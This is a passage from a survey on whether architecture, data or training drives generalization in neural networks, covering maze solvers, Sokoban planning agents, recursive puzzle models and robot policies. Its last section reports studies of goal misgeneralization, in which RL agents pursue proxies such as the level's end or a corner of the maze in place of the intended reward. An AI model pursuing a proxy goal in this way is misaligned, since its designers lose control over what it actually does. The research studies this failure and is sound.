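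DT-Net often stops matching dead-end filling when the start has several neighbours. If the start in the example is D instead of A, dead-end filling also removes A and correctly leaves D–E–F–I. DT-Net fails on more than a quarter of 9-by-9 mazes of this kind. Every start cell in its training data had exactly one neighbour, so the data did not determine what the network should do with two or three. Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training mazes, and that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization.

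They also examined what happens to the state after thousands of iterations. Bansal and colleagues had thought that their networks' state eventually stopped changing. PI-Net's did on every maze, but DT-Net's usually alternated between two states, as it did on all 100 mazes of 39 by 39. This did not affect DT-Net's accuracy, since both states can give the same answer. However, a program that runs until the state stops changing would never finish.

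### Adding loops to the training mazes

One remedy is to include loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues did this by training new copies of DT-Net, along with a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, on 9-by-9 mazes in which the generator opened each wall with a small probability. Raising that probability from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved accuracy over the full range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net.

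But the networks then became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. They also no longer behaved like any algorithm the researchers could identify, and their accuracy declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. One possible reason is that a solver for mazes with loops has to compare the lengths of routes, whereas dead-end filling only needs to record whether each cell is open. Large mazes contain routes longer than any in a small maze, so the network would have to extrapolate to longer lengths as well as repeat a rule.

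After training on mazes with loops, DT-Net and IT-Net generalized about equally well, although they differ in architecture and training method. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training data mattered more than the choice of model. The choice of model mattered more when the training mazes had no loops. DT-Net then did better on larger mazes, and IT-Net did better on mazes with loops.

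Newer recursive networks can solve harder mazes with very few weights. The smallest network in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), for example, has 9,000. However, the standard benchmark on which these networks score highly does not include mazes larger than those in training.

### A recurrent agent in Sokoban

Unlike a maze solver that gives one answer to one image, an agent makes a series of moves, each of which can affect what it can do later. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a recurrent agent for such problems, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that stores a set of features for each square of a grid and updates them with convolutions.

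The DRC(3,3) version stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack three times before every move. Each layer has its own weights, which it reuses in all three runs. The agent keeps its state from one move to the next, and every layer receives the current observation again in each run, much like recall in the maze networks. The agent trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The table shows the share of new levels of the same kind that different agents solved after a billion steps.

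| Agent | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 99% |
| Deep convolutional network (ResNet) | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 92% |
| LSTM with a flat state instead of a grid | 74% |
| Value iteration network | 56% |

The value iteration network has the strongest bias towards planning, since its structure copies a standard planning algorithm for moving around a grid. In a navigation task that fits this structure, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 30%. After ten million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% and the value iteration network solved 97%. In Sokoban, where moving the player also moves boxes, the value iteration network performed worst.

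Guez and colleagues also tested extrapolation by adding boxes without enlarging the grid. With seven boxes instead of four, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. The performance of an earlier agent that simulated possible futures with a learned model had fallen by 34%.

Repetition only partly explains why DRC(3,3) does better than DRC(1,1), because DRC(3,3) also has more layers and about 300,000 more weights. Running one layer nine times per move worked less well than running three layers three times. A network with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly but solved 94% of a harder set of levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). But all these agents carry their state between moves, so even the nine-layer network repeats its computation over an episode.

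The DRC agent also learned Box-World faster than the relational agent of Zambaldi and colleagues. After 200 million steps it solved about 80% of levels, compared with less than 10% for the relational agent, though several methods eventually came close to 100%. An agent can therefore learn Box-World's training distribution without attention. The comparison covers learning speed, not performance on the longer levels where the relational agent did well.

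### Plans inside the agent

Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solved about 5% more of the harder levels when forced to wait a few steps before their first move. An agent that plans would benefit from the extra time, but this result doesn't show what happens during the wait. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for a plan in the agent's internal state.

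They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square, and both predicted far better than probes given the observation instead.

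When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Many routes appeared to grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent often changed routes that turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate during extra waiting steps. Bush and colleagues show similar plans in levels with additional boxes and targets, but only in individual examples, without a success rate.

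A probe may find information that the agent never uses, so they also changed the plans and observed the effect. For a square at position $(x, y)$ with state $g_{x,y}$, they added the probe's weights $w_k$ for the desired prediction $k$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The experiment used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without the change, the agent chose the short route. With it, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases for its own movement and 56% to 81% for the box, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's movement and 4% to 32% for the box, with large variation. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans that the probes read.

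Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that it gains extra time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles occur in the first few moves of a level, when a hasty push does the most harm. The plan also improves faster during the circles, gaining 0.96 percentage points per step on a standard accuracy score, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

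A network can form a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory, and could read its future box movements from its layers about as well as they could from the recurrent network. But the ResNet has to recompute its plan at every move, and waiting doesn't improve the plan. So in this game, recurrence mainly let the agent keep working on the same plan.

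### The layer that blocked larger levels

The ConvLSTM layers can run on a grid of any size, but the original DRC agent cannot. Its last part flattens the state of the 10-by-10 grid into a list of 3,200 numbers, as the Impala network does, and passes the list to a fully connected layer with about 0.8 million weights. That layer cannot accept the longer list that a larger grid would produce.

Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this part with a much smaller one of about 135 weights, without retraining the ConvLSTM layers. At every square, the same probes estimate the agent's next action from the state. The new part combines the average of these estimates, their maximum and the share that are positive, which it can do for any number of squares. On medium-difficulty levels, it chose the same action as the original part 77.9% of the time.

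They tested the modified agent on levels that people had designed.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the agent solved had three to four times the area of the training levels and three to four times as many boxes. So the agent's planning extends beyond the training size, which the fully connected part had obscured. But the agent failed on most of the larger levels.

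The decline from 45% to 13% is hard to interpret because the larger levels may also be harder puzzles. In one easy collection, the difference was much smaller, with the agent solving 74% of the 19 larger levels and 85% of all 60. Some failures may also come from the new output part, whose outputs often differed from those of the old one.

A simpler test separates size from difficulty. The researchers built levels with one long zig-zag corridor, where the only challenge is to push boxes a long way. The agent solved all the levels up to 15 by 15. It solved none that were 16 by 16 or larger, even though they needed no new skill, and however long it spent computing before it moved.

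### How a plan grows, and why it fades

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues explain this failure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), where they work out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. A channel is one of the features that a layer stores for every square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of the plan, and named these path channels. In a channel for "push right", for example, a high value on a square means that the agent intends to push a box right from there. Erasing the values that the path channels carried over from the previous move lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels.

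The plan begins as short pieces next to boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then copy a high value from one square to the next in the direction of the push. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Separate kernels let the path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the plan tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

When a path reaches a wall, the network puts a negative value on that square, and the same kernels carry it back along the path. This erases the last part of the plan so another branch can grow. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive when a plan was about to be erased. In the channels for distant future moves, this saved the plan 85% of the time.

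If two complete routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains. The winner is usually the shorter route, because its pieces meet sooner. In one test, the researchers gave the agent a route of 13 squares and another of 7, each complete except for its last two squares. The agent chose the longer one. It had no direct preference for short routes. It chose them in ordinary levels because the plan grows at a limited speed.

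Path channels, plan-extension kernels and the competition between directions also appeared in four more training runs with different seeds. This suggests that the recurrent convolutional design and the task lead to this solution fairly reliably, though the analysis did not cover other architectures.

The algorithm handles long plans poorly because the values in the path channels shrink as the plan gets longer. As a rough illustration, suppose each extension keeps 90% of the previous value. After 10 squares, 35% is left, which may be enough, but after 40 squares only 1.5% is left. Training on a 10-by-10 grid rarely requires plans that long, so it does little to strengthen the kernels. In a 40-by-40 level, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

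When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the state by 1.2, without retraining, the agent could solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that it had previously solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. In the illustration, multiplying by 1.2 would change 90% to 108%, so the value would grow with distance until it reached the network's built-in limits.

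However, when the kernels were strengthened by a factor of 1.4, the plan in the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop, and the network could no longer erase it. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing.) Even with a factor of 1.2, the plan fades in much larger levels. The convolutions let the agent apply its planning rule anywhere on a grid of any size, but training tuned the rule's strength to the distances in a 10-by-10 room.

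## How much of the gain comes from data and training instead?

Data and training often account for most of the gain when the test stays close to the training data. In several controlled comparisons, better starting weights or a better training procedure changed the results more than a change of architecture did. On tests further from the training data, more experience of the same kind stops helping, but restricting the information available to a network may still make a large difference.

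Each alternative explanation for a new architecture's success needs its own test. Researchers can test the role of starting weights by giving every architecture weights tuned on related tasks and checking whether the performance gap remains. They can test the role of the environment by changing it while keeping the agent the same, and the role of the training procedure by using it to train an ordinary network. To test the role of data variety, they can vary data and architecture separately and compare the effects.

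### Starting weights

Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. Meta-training searches for weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. The network practises on many small tasks, and on each one it takes a single learning step from the starting weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

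Here $\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the error on a few labelled examples, $\alpha$ holds a learned step size for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The procedure then adjusts $\theta$ and $\alpha$ so that $\theta'$ makes fewer errors on other examples of the same task. After thousands of practice tasks, the starting weights reflect what those tasks have in common.

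In one experiment, each task was a rule about 16 objects, such as "red and small". The comparison networks had the same architectures but started from random weights and took 200 ordinary training steps. The table gives accuracy on new rules after 5 or 15 labelled examples.

| Network and input | 5 examples, random start | 5 examples, meta-trained | 15 examples, random start | 15 examples, meta-trained |
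|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, image | 63.5% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| Convolutional network, image | 71.7% | 84.2% | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, image | 71.5% | 84.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Transformer, image | 71.6% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Perceptron, bits | 67.1% | 82.9% | 86.2% | 96.5% |
| LSTM, bits | 73.4% | 85.6% | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| Transformer, bits | 70.2% | 85.6% | 86.4% | 95.5% |

With five examples, meta-training shrinks the gap between the best and worst rows from 9.9 points to 3.5. Some of this is unavoidable, because accuracies have less room to differ as they approach 100%. The worst network made 37% more errors than the best when starting from random weights and 25% more after meta-training, so the relative difference in errors shrank less than the accuracy gap did. Still, meta-training improved every row by 12 to 19 points, more than any change of architecture or encoding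 did. It also trained the networks on many related rules, so in this experiment the meta-trained starting weights store information from that additional data.

Architecture mattered more in a handwriting test, where networks had to tell 20 characters apart after five examples of each. Meta-training raised the transformer's accuracy from 12% to 90%, above the 74% that the convolutional network reached from random weights. But meta-training also raised the convolutional network to 95%, and the LSTM reached only 26%. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets, the transformer fell to 55%, while the convolutional network still scored 90% because its built-in assumption about images partly made up for the missing variety.

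Meta-training hurt performance on tasks far from the practice tasks. The networks had to learn the remainder after division by some number $m$, from noisy examples with inputs between 0 and 99. After practice with $m$ from 1 to 20, every architecture fitted those functions with a squared error below 0.3. With $m$ from 21 to 40, the errors were between 52 and 113. The same architectures did better when trained for ten steps from random weights, with errors between 22 and 60. The LSTM was the best of the four on familiar values of $m$ and the worst on distant ones. Bencomo and colleagues plotted its outputs and found that it kept producing curves like those from practice, despite clear evidence for a different function.

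They conclude that stronger architectural constraints may be necessary for this kind of extrapolation. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they tried only four general-purpose architectures, all of which failed.

### The same agent in different surroundings

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used one plain agent throughout. A convolutional network processed the image, an LSTM processed the words of an instruction, and a second LSTM served as memory. The agent had no attention or slots, but in a simulated 3D room it could follow instructions it had not been trained on. After learning to lift every object and to put some of them on a bed or a tray, it could put the others there too, with over 90% success.

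The researchers then looked for harder tests and changed what the agent experienced.

| Test instruction | Change in experience | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find something that is *not* a given object | "Not" trained with 100 objects instead of 6 | 40% | 78% |
| Put an object on the bed for the first time | View centred on the agent instead of a fixed view from above | 40% | 60% |
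| Put an object on the bed for the first time | 3D room instead of a flat grid | 40% | 63% |
| Find a new combination of colour and shape | Moving agent instead of a single still image | 80% | 100% |

The room in the negation test held two objects, so an agent that guessed would be right half the time. An agent trained on six objects did worse than that because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects, which gives no guidance about an object that isn't on the list. With 40 training objects, success was 60%. As the number of training objects grew, the agent generalized better, but its training accuracy fell from 100% to 91%.

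Centring the view accounts for most of the difference between the grid and the 3D room. The same change helped Charniak's gridworld policies, and one could equally call it a change of encoding. In a control experiment, hiding part of the grid without centring the view did not give the same benefit.

The comparison with still images is harder to interpret. The two networks were identical except for the last layer, and Hill and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage to the many views it received in training. But the agent could also walk up to the objects during the test, while the classifier received a single image taken from a distance. The classifier also scored slightly lower in training, at 95% against the agent's 100%.

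Every test used the same architecture, so the results show that experience matters a great deal, but they don't show whether another architecture would have learned "not" from six objects.

### Exchanging the parts of a puzzle solver

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) looked like a success for architecture when it appeared in 2025. It has 27 million weights in two recurrent modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, an arrangement its designers compared to the brain. They reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. HRM and its successors are puzzle solvers, not agents, and their scores are no guide to what the best current systems achieve. They are useful here because other researchers have analysed them thoroughly.

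ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports tests of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) that changed one part of the system at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same pipeline without any tuning, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

A loop around the network made a much larger difference. The loop feeds the network's result back in for another round, and training corrects the answer after each one. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training, even though the loop resembles the repeated computation of the maze networks, which is a matter of architecture. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but then allowed only one scored over 15 points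 higher than a network trained with one.

HRM trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, but never on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the training set, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from fitting the test puzzles' examples. HRM also trained on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, but 30 copies were enough to come within 4% of the best result.

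While solving a puzzle, HRM receives only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not the example pairs. It must have learned in training which rule belongs to each identifier. It can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier is new, so its score does not measure zero-shot generalization in the sense used for agents.

The Tiny Recursive Model works the same way. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million weights, and the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 40.3% to 44.6%. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a released version that scored 40%. With a blank or random puzzle identifier, it scored 0%. This was largely inevitable, since a single grid without examples doesn't reveal the rule, but it confirms that the network's stored solutions are tied to the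 identifiers. They also found that 10.75 of the 40 points came from solving 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. After the first of four recursion steps, the score was already 38.25%, so the later steps added little at test time.

On difficult Sudoku puzzles the gain was larger, from 55.0% for HRM to 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau undid the changes one by one.

| Version of the Tiny Recursive Model | Sudoku accuracy |
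|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% |
| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Self-attention instead of a perceptron across cells | 74.7% |
| Training signal sent back through the last step only | 56.5% |

The change in the last row affects only training, and it lowers accuracy more than any other. It restores a shortcut that HRM used to save memory, and the resulting accuracy is almost the same as HRM's.

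However, the same study shows one of the clearest effects of architecture. With the same training recipe, the perceptron across cells beat self-attention by 12.7 points on Sudoku but solved none of the 30-by-30 mazes, while self-attention solved 85.3% of them. A layer with one weight for every pair of cells needs 6,561 weights for a Sudoku grid and 810,000 for a maze of this size, and there were only 1,000 training mazes.

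*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) simplifies the design further by replacing the model's two internal states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate work, with a single state. Merging them without other changes leads to overfitting, with 55.0% accuracy on Sudoku. Accuracy rises to 92.1% when parts of the single state change slowly, each averaging over many steps, and the network reads its answer only from those parts. The paper's version of the original model reaches 88.3%. The two states apparently helped by making the answer change more slowly, which a single state can also do.

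Glass and colleagues also found a mistake in the maze data. A maze can have several equally short paths, and the program that produced the answers always broke ties in the same way. The original training code rotated or flipped each maze together with its marked path, so the path in the copy was often not the one the program would have chosen. With the paths recomputed, the original model reached 94.5% at its best, compared with the published 85.3%. The published improvement over HRM on mazes was 10.8 points, so correcting the labels seems to raise accuracy about as much as the new design did. This comparison is loose because Glass and colleagues also changed the optimizer, and their own run with the faulty labels scored only 11.7%.

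### How varied the data are

Li and Webb (2026) varied data and architecture separately in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, using networks small enough to train from scratch. In their task, "cup hat cup, pen dog" should continue with "pen", because the example ends by repeating its first word. "Cup hat hat, pen dog" should continue with "dog". The actual tokens were arbitrary, so a network could learn either the general pattern or patterns specific to particular tokens.

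To find out which, they recorded the network's average internal activity at the third token under each rule. Let $\hat{e}_{ABA}$ and $\hat{e}_{ABB}$ be these averages and $z$ the activity for one new prompt that follows the first rule. The researchers changed it to

$$z' = z - \hat{e}_{ABA} + \hat{e}_{ABB}$$

while leaving every word in the prompt alone. If the network represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should flip from "pen" to "dog". The flip rate is the share of prompts where this happens.

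| What varied in training | Flip rate, least varied | Flip rate, most varied |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 100,000 examples | about 0% | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 or 500 tokens | 0% | nearly 100% |
| 2 or 10 rules, with 100 tokens | 5% | 95% |
| All or none of the tokens confined to one role | about 0% | 98% |

High accuracy did not guarantee a high flip rate. With 100 tokens and two rules, the networks answered new prompts correctly but rarely flipped, so they had found some other solution that worked on the training distribution. The flip rate rose only after much longer training. The difference affected behaviour when the researchers restricted each token to one role in training, so that "cup", for example, might always come first, and then reversed the roles in the test. Networks with a large vocabulary passed this test, while those with a small one failed.

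Changing the architecture had little effect. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, such as separate queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at 90% to 100%. A perceptron without attention reached 100% in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, twice as many as the transformer.

This is strong evidence that attention is unnecessary for this skill, but the setup suits a perceptron in two ways. Every prompt has the same length, so the network never has to handle a larger input, and perceptrons failed in the robot experiments when extra objects made the input larger. The perceptron also used one shared table to encode a token wherever it appeared, so it didn't have to learn that "cup" in the first position and "cup" in the third are the same word. Li and Webb also note that their networks developed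 only part of the mechanism that earlier work had found in large language models.

### When more data of the same kind don't help

Variety works by making shortcuts fail during training. Another approach is to withhold from the network the information that a shortcut needs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing two six-layer transformers trained on the same expressions. The task was to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, so the steps in this example give 4, 6 and 7. One network wrote out all its steps and could read everything it had written. The other solved each subproblem in a fresh context containing nothing else, and passed back only the answer.

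| Length of the written steps, relative to the training limit | Full view | Current subproblem only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

A standard result in learning theory explains why the two are equal within the training range. Suppose a learner always picks the rule with the shortest description that fits its $n$ examples, and the correct rule takes $k$ bits to describe. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

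$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.7%. A network with the full view needs a longer description, because it also has to work out which part of the text belongs to the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that the description grows by at most a constant factor plus a fixed amount. If it doubled in length, the limit would rise only to 1.4%, and more data would reduce both figures towards zero.

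The formula applies only when test examples come from the same source as the training examples. If some feature of the full text predicts the training answers and is simpler to describe than the real rule, the same preference for short descriptions leads the learner to that shortcut, however many examples it gets. Yang and colleagues tested this by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one version, the final answer in training always equalled a value from deep inside the computation. When that link no longer held at test time, the network with the full view gave the planted value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time, while the restricted network was right 87.3% of the time. Across six planted shortcuts, the network with the full view scored at most 14.7% and the restricted network at least 86.0%.

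These planted shortcuts are better evidence than the table of lengths, because longer texts contain positions that the full-view network never trained on, which may account for some of its collapse. The experiment also did not include training data varied enough to expose the shortcuts. Such data might have helped the full-view network, as a large vocabulary helped Li and Webb's. The restricted view requires a designer to know in advance what information each subproblem needs. If a subproblem depended on something outside its own context, the restricted network could not solve it.

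### Symmetry in robot policies

For large robot policies, the same question often concerns rotation. When the scene rotates, the correct movement rotates with it. A designer can build this equivariance into the network or try to get it another way.

*EfficientFlow* (2025) builds symmetry into the architecture and cites many studies in which equivariant policies needed fewer demonstrations. *Pix2Act* (2026) instead relies on data, transforming images and actions together to create new training examples. This does not constrain the architecture, but it requires images and actions to share a coordinate system, and how well the policy respects the symmetry depends on training. *Eq.Bot* (2025) points out that ordinary convolutional and transformer policies can learn geometric regularities from demonstrations but are not guaranteed to respect rotations. It standardizes the orientation at the network's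 input and output, leaving the network itself unchanged.

A further option is to divide the work. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) combines a learned network $\phi$ with a fixed formula $D$ that turns the network's output into an action. Let $m$ describe the robot's configuration and $g$ a transformation of it, and leave out the image and the instruction, which stay the same. If $\phi$ ignores the transformation and $D$ follows it, then

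$$\pi(g m) = D\big(g m, \phi(g m)\big) = D\big(g m, \phi(m)\big) = g\,D\big(m, \phi(m)\big) = g\,\pi(m)$$

so the whole policy follows it too. The formula $D$ has this property by design, but the proof also needs $\phi$ to be invariant, and a network that only approximates invariance gives a policy that is only approximately equivariant.

The case for built-in symmetry is strongest when demonstrations are scarce, because the network doesn't have to learn from them what a rotation does. The advantage may fade with plentiful data, as the advantage of slots over image patches did with larger networks and more training images. Controlled comparisons at the scale of large pretrained policies are hard to find. A fair comparison would train two policies of the same size on the same demonstrations, one with the symmetry built in and one with rotated copies of the data, and repeat this with increasingly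 large sets. It would also have to test both policies at angles missing from the demonstrations and the copies, where symmetry learned from examples isn't guaranteed to hold.

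## Does architecture decide which goal an agent pursues in a new environment?

Architecture can influence which goal an agent pursues in a new environment, but there is little evidence that it determines that goal. Researchers have changed agents' goals without changing the architecture, by altering the training levels, the sequence of training tasks or only the random seed. The best evidence for an effect of architecture comes from a study of instructions that contain "not". Agents that followed new instructions differed in the size and spacing of their convolutional filters from agents that moved around competently but ignored the instructions.

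### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in modified Procgen games. Their agents used the Impala network without memory and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In CoinRun, only the coin gave reward, and in training it was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents that had learned to run to the end instead of to the coin still avoided enemies and obstacles. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization.

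Similarly, in a maze game, a mouse that always found its cheese in the top right corner during training went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position in training varied within a region around the corner, agents still used location as a cue until the region was quite large.

In a second maze game, the goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random in every level, so the agent could not rely on position. The test levels contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking them up always helped. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

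CoinRun also shows that a single network can learn two different proxies. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and both read from the same convolutional layers. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. An actor that had learned to value the wall, as the critic had, would have stopped there, so the actor had instead learned to move right.

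### Why the reward does not separate the two goals

Let $R(\tau)$ be the reward for an episode $\tau$ if the coin is what counts, and $R'(\tau)$ the reward if reaching the end of the level is what counts. The network's weights $\theta$ give each episode a probability $p_\theta(\tau)$, and training adjusts the weights to increase

$$J_R(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

In the original training levels, the coin is always at the end, so an agent that reaches one reaches the other. $R(\tau)$ and $R'(\tau)$ are then equal for every possible episode, so $J_R(\theta)$ and $J_{R'}(\theta)$ are equal for every setting of the weights, and so are their gradients. Two training runs with the same seed, one rewarding the coin and the other rewarding the end of the level, would make identical updates and finish with identical weights. Which goal the agent pursues must therefore depend on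 what it observes, on the inductive biases of the network and training algorithm, or on chance, rather than on the reward. A similar ambiguity may explain the maze networks that failed on loops.

A few training levels where the goals conflict may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a training set where a share $\alpha$ of the levels distinguish the two goals. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, the average loss is at most 0.001. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, it can produce this policy whenever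 $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The paper's theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't model.

### Several goals in one policy

An agent may not have a single goal for its architecture to determine. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverge, the network went to the cheese about 71% of the time.

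A simple statistical model predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The model used three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in the image, even if the walls made the route long. Convolutional layers might produce this effect because they combine nearby parts of an image first, but the study didn't include another kind of network. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

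Mini and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. With values from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. Raising one of the 32,768 values in that layer was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

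Calling this network a corner-seeker or a cheese-seeker would therefore leave out most of its behaviour. A fair comparison of two architectures would have to measure how often each network pursues each goal, and under what conditions.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why convolutional agents seemed to prefer colour to shape in the yellow gem experiment. They noticed that shrinking the original test's images to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent receives made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with 5 by 5 cells, pure colours and shapes that stayed visible.

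Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the red line was replaced with a green one, many preferred the line. A general preference for colour would not explain this change, because neither line is yellow.

The likely explanation is how computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. The table shows in which grids each object is visible against a black background.

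| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | yes | yes |
| Yellow gem | yes | yes |
| Red line | yes | no |
| Green line | no | yes |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it uses only the green channel, it can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. An agent that uses only the red channel can't detect a green line. The training task favours neither channel, and agents offered a red line and a green line on a black background split roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference.

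If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They did, but the relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. The explanation also doesn't show why an agent that uses the green channel would choose a green line over a yellow gem, since both are visible in that channel. Some agents may also have learned something about shape.

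Some seeds produced very rare behaviour. Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line with the same architecture and training procedure, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

### Goals that persist after later training

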